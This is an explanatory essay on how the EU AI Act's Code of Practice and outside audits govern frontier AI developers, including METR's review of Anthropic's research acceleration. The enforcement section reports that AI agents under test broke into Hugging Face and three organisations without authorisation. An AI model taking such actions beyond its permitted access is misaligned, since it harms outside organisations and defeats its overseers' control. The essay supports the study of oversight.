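Under Measure 4.1, a company decides for itself which risks are acceptable, within some limits. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. The company explains why its way of using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty.

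Suppose a company decides that a model reaches a cyberattack tier if it breaks into a simulated corporate network in at least half of its attempts. The company's new model succeeds in 21 of 50 attempts (42%), so it concludes that the model is below the tier and that the risk is acceptable.

The company must document this in its safety framework and its Model Report. The framework contains the tier, the reasons for it, the safeguards the company would add on reaching it, and an estimate of when that will happen. The Model Report, which the company prepares before release, contains a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

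A company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it. It sends the Model Report by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If officials think the company is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The public may see only summaries, which the company has to publish only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Readers may learn more from the frameworks that California requires large developers to publish.

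Officials could easily prove some breaches from the documents. For example, a company might define a tier that can't be measured, such as "strong hacking ability", have no tier above its current model, or release a model after its own criteria had shown the risk to be unacceptable.

With 50 attempts, a measured rate of 42% is compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 56%, so the model may already have reached the tier's 50% threshold. Because the safety margin must allow for limitations in the tests, a company that treated 42% as safely below 50% would have a weak case. However, the Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

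Officials would find it harder to argue that the tier itself is too high. Tiers must be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary links to best practice or better, and it defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best. A company can therefore defend a lax tier by pointing to its competitors, and if they all relaxed their tiers, best practice would become laxer too. As a safeguard, the framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary places beyond best practice. The AI Office can also compare all signatories' unredacted frameworks and ask why one company tolerates more risk than another.

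Under Measure 4.2, signatories commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026 but remains a signatory, so it still has this conditional commitment to the EU. Dropping the promise is formally compatible with the commitment because Anthropic defines which risks are acceptable. But it must now justify that definition to a regulator, which SB 53 does not require.

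### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

The Code also requires companies to have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company must give them adequate access, including, as appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and the drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

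A company can do without outsiders in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question.
- The company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

To use the exception for similar models, a company's new model must score no higher on benchmarks than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The reference model can be one that the company released before the Code appeared, even if no outsider had tested it, or a later model that went through the full risk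 assessment.

A company could exploit this exception by comparing each new model only with the previous one and calling every improvement minor. If five successive models each scored two points higher on a benchmark than the one before, the last would be ten points above the original without any outsider having tested it. The Code lets companies disregard only increases that do not materially raise the risk, and a company loses the exception if there are reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown. But officials would still have to notice the trend across several reports.

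The company must include in its Model Report any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. It must also describe the access and resources they had, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain which exception applied. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, so the public may learn of results the company would rather keep private.

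Officials could prove a breach if the company had used no outside evaluators and given no valid reason, or if its evaluator got most of its income from the company. Giving testers two days would be hard to defend. A dispute about qualifications would be harder to settle. If three groups answered the public call and the company rejected them all, citing weak information security, the AI Office could ask for the applications and judge the reasons, but it would be second-guessing a security decision that may have been sincere.

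A company can release a model even after a damning evaluation, and only has to tell the AI Office whether and how the findings affected its decision. But if it ignored clear evidence that the model had crossed a risk tier, it would have difficulty justifying the risk as acceptable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could engage with providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems, up to €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

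The first serious test came when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing and Anthropic's models, in similar incidents also during testing, gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July) reported that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies.

The AI Office's first reported use of its new powers followed within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the office asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the developers. In October she said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Those topics correspond closely to measures in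 the Code.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the inquiries. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation or a fine.

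### Is an escaped test still research?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI model before the model goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that the 2026 amendments left this exclusion unchanged. Lawyers told reporters in October that it puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers.

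Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Breaking into a real company's servers looks like a real-world event, but an accident of this kind does not easily fit the definition. Still, a court might hesitate to let a company escape the rules through its own failure to keep a test inside the laboratory.

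The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from the *development* of a model as well as from its sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the exemption protects experiments on models that never reach the market, while a provider that sells a model is responsible for the risks it took in developing it. However, Article 2(8) excludes "any" testing activity before a model goes on the market, and does not limit this to models that never reach it.

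The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by looking at models already on sale. Under the Code, a company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. One possible ground is a serious incident involving the model or a similar one. If the escaped models resembled products Europeans were already using, officials could ask whether the company had reconsidered the risks of those products, whatever the legal status of the test.

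The Code's other measures are of limited use here. Signatories promise sandboxes, or isolated environments for running models, but mainly to stop a model from copying its own parameters out of the company, so an attack on somebody else's servers does not necessarily breach that promise. The reporting measure fits better because it expressly includes cyberattacks, without California's threshold of death, injury or catastrophic risk. But if the research exemption applies, a company that reported late would have broken only a voluntary promise.

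OpenAI could object to a fine over the July attack on Hugging Face. Article 55 already applied then, but the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August. An investigation into what the company did after that date would be less open to this objection.

### Principles first, rules later

Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues defended a version of this approach in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI. They granted that specific rules are cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty. But they argued that such rules age quickly and encourage box-ticking, and that general principles suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour to require. They recommended starting with principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and generally making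 rules more specific as safety practices mature.

Anderljung later helped draft the Code as a vice-chair of one of its working groups. The paper treats principles and rules as compatible, because the right level of detail can differ between requirements. The Code fits this idea well, with specific rules for storing a model's parameters, where security engineers know what works, and more general ones for acceptable risk, where there is no agreed measure.

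However, the drafting did not move steadily towards more specific rules. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included key performance indicators alongside its commitments and measures, to help show whether a company was keeping its promises. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters described their work as refining commitments and measures, and the final chapter has no separate indicators. They may have concluded that safety practice was too young for fixed indicators, which would support the paper's argument. But some companies had complained publicly that the drafts demanded too much, so lobbying could also explain the change.

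Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with companies' published policies and model documentation. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters largely wrote down what leading developers already said they did, although a passage in a policy does not prove that a company follows it.

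The paper's prediction that rules will become more specific depends on safety practice continuing to improve. But several leading companies have weakened their promises to pause, and competition gives them a reason to weaken others. Because the code measures companies partly against one another, a regulator that waits for practice to mature could end up with a looser standard than it started with.

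Close supervision was meant to guard against this, but for the first year after the duties began the AI Office could not compel anyone to cooperate. It also has a modest staff for judging tests designed by some of the world's richest companies. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office had more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its safety unit.

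The Act also sets no date for moving from general rules to specific ones. The AI Office can encourage signatories to revise the Code, and it chairs a taskforce where they discuss how to apply it. A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code, but the European standards bodies are already years behind on standards for high-risk AI. To set binding tiers for cyberattacks itself, the Commission might first have to declare the Code inadequate after having endorsed it.

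## Outside audits of frontier AI companies

A regulator with a small staff does not have to do all the checking itself. Securities regulators have private auditors check a company's accounts first, and the AI Office or California's attorney general could similarly use auditors to check whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks. So far, outsiders have mostly tested the companies' models or commented on what the companies write about risk.

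### Tests, reviews and audits

A company's framework might promise that, before releasing each major model, the company will test whether it can help with biological weapons and have its safety officer approve the results. An evaluator would test the model and report how much it helps. A reviewer of the company's risk report would judge whether the results support the company's conclusion that the risk is low. A compliance auditor would check that the company has dated results and the officer's approval, and that both came before the release.

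The answers can differ, because a company might skip its promised tests and release a model that turns out to be harmless.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began by testing models and now also reviews risk reports. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey that METR faulted for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also runs its own investigations, such as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Neither the review nor the report audited whether a company had followed its framework.

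### Proposals for compliance audits

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent party check whether a company complies with its own framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

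Proponents expect outside reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more carefully and to give staff and outsiders a reason to believe that they do. The drawbacks are the cost, the chance of leaking secrets and the damage to a company's reputation if the reviewer finds a breach. The risk to reputation is also what makes a review effective, and it may explain why few companies have volunteered.

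For each practical question, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. One question is who should carry out the review. A large accounting firm knows how to collect evidence but may not understand how a company tests a model for dangerous abilities. An AI evaluation group has the opposite strengths, so a joint team makes sense. Another question is what the reviewers may have access to. Interviews can reveal what a company left out of its minutes and test logs.

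The company and the reviewer must also agree on what to publish. Readers would learn very little if told only that a review took place, but a full report could expose security weaknesses. A list of the promises examined, with a finding for each, would be a reasonable compromise.

Even a modest review might have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. A reviewer drawing up a checklist from OpenAI's framework would have had to ask whether high cyber risk alone triggered the extra safeguards, and OpenAI would have had to answer before the release instead of after it.

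Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against outside standards too. Their paper is a project of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. The paper uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the result.

At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company gives them. At AAL-2, they examine the whole organisation and see more of its internal records. AAL-4, the highest level, is a continuous audit meant to remain reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because auditors do not yet have the methods for the highest levels.

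The levels would make it harder for a company to claim that "outside experts" had reviewed a model when those experts had only chatted with it for two days. But the levels measure how thorough an audit is, not how safe the company is, so a company could do badly in a very thorough audit.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how far outsiders can currently get in checking a threshold, in this case the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold can be triggered if the company's overall pace of progress doubles, so that Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even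 greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic does "observe or expect" all this.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and data on computing power and headcount, but could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

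Anthropic also let METR read the private version of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

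In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. The reviewers agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's public sentence was true as written, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody outside the company could have known how close the call was without the private version.

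The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was broader. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was a composite benchmark score that rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but was very uncertain.

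These numbers are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because the answer depends on the baseline. Under the policy, Anthropic compares its pace both with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI helped much and with the pace it would expect now without that help. With the old pace set at 1, the current pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 without it, and its current pace is about 1.7 times that. On these rough figures, the pace has doubled relative to the past but not relative to what it would be now without AI. An auditor would need to know how to treat a case where the two comparisons give different results.

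Informed readers disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### The evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's reports. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for the broader assessment, including forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where those conclusions depended on redacted information.

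Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster AI research would add to the danger the threshold is meant to detect. The secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

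### A threshold declared in a prospectus

Anthropic was then preparing to go public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November it wrote in an amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it amended the filing again and announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim to have observed the doubling in its current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

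Investors can sue over a material misstatement in such a filing, so the sentence about AI research carries more legal weight than a blog post would. The filing must also include financial statements that an independent accountant has audited, but no auditor had to examine that sentence.

There is a good argument for wording a threshold as an expectation. By the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the research behind it is over, and Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The drawback is that the evidence becomes the company's own forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

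Financial auditors face a similar problem. A bank must estimate how much it will lose on its loans, and nobody can look up the correct figure. Under US auditing standards, the auditor can test how the bank made its estimate, make an independent estimate for comparison, or look at what happened afterwards.

All three methods would work for an AI company. An auditor could ask for the dated forecast, the assumptions behind it and the names of the people who approved it. METR's estimate gives a rough idea of what an independent one might look like. A year later, the auditor could compare the forecast with the models the company had built. A company that always forecast 1.9 and always reached 2.5 would need to explain why its forecasts were consistently too low.

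These methods depend on the company making forecasts. A framework could therefore require one every quarter, with a written reason whenever the company does not expect to cross a threshold.

Auditors can more easily check what a company does after crossing a threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search for insider threats from both humans and AIs. An auditor could check whether those records exist and cover every important team. In the November filing, though, Anthropic told investors only that it was evaluating the implications. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry in its policy, but says it cannot commit to following them alone, so an auditor could not hold it to them.

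### What the law requires

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material, assessed the company's internal controls, and reported any breach of the bill's safety duties. Developers would have published a redacted report and given the attorney general the full version on request. A state board would have written binding rules for the audits.

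An earlier version of SB 53 would have reintroduced an audit requirement starting in 2030, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties. New York's amended RAISE Act does not require a compliance audit either.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors "or evaluators". A company could therefore keep the promise by having an outside evaluator test its models, without letting anyone check whether it follows its framework. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police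 themselves on safety.

The EU goes further on testing, since the Code of Practice normally requires independent evaluators to test a model before release. However, each company reviews its own compliance with its framework. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it must decide to do so in each case.

The EU already requires outside audits in another industry. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year, covering their legal duties and any commitments they have made under the Act's codes of conduct. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the company normally has a month to report what it has done about the auditor's recommendations and to justify any decision not to follow one. A similar clause in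 the AI Act would replace a company's review of its own framework with an outside audit, though the company would still choose the auditor.

### Independence

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a conflict of interest when it audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It also made a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

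The audited company still pays the auditor, as the French maker of the faulty breast implants did, but these rules give its managers less control over the auditor. An AI company could adopt several of them before any law requires it. For example, its independent directors could choose the auditor and receive the unredacted report.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. But it still needs their invitation, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it again. Only a legal right of access, like the one SB 1047 would have given auditors, would remove that dependence.

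Among other conditions, Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company. In October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a large business partnership with Anthropic to help clients adopt Claude. US rules would probably bar an accounting firm with that sort of tie from auditing Anthropic's books. Accenture may still do careful work, but the partnership gives readers less reason to rely on it.

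### Too few auditors and no agreed criteria

METR spent about half a person-year (two and a half people for eleven weeks) largely on one threshold at one company. Repeating this twice a year for four risks at five companies would take about 21 full-time auditors. That would be a small staff for an accounting firm, but the auditors would need to understand frontier training methods, and most people who understand them work for the companies. Firms that certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 could take over some of the checks on documents and approvals, but they would need specialists to judge a capability threshold.

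Setting criteria for audits may be harder than staffing them. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove and nobody has settled methods for measuring that risk. She thinks outsiders should act more like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible so that others can judge the conclusions and the investigators. The redactions at Anthropic show how difficult publishing evidence is, even for an investigator with unusual access.

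She is right about the largest questions, but an auditor can already check whether a company kept the plainer promises in its framework, such as testing a model before releasing it, having the right person approve the results, and publishing a risk report on time. Waiting for the science to mature would leave these promises unchecked too.

For everything else, auditors could also borrow the "disclaimer of opinion" from accounting, a formal statement that financial auditors may issue when they cannot get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. An AI auditor could issue one for each promise that was too vague to test and each threshold for which the company had withheld its forecasts. Companies might respond by deleting the promises, but they would have to do so in public.
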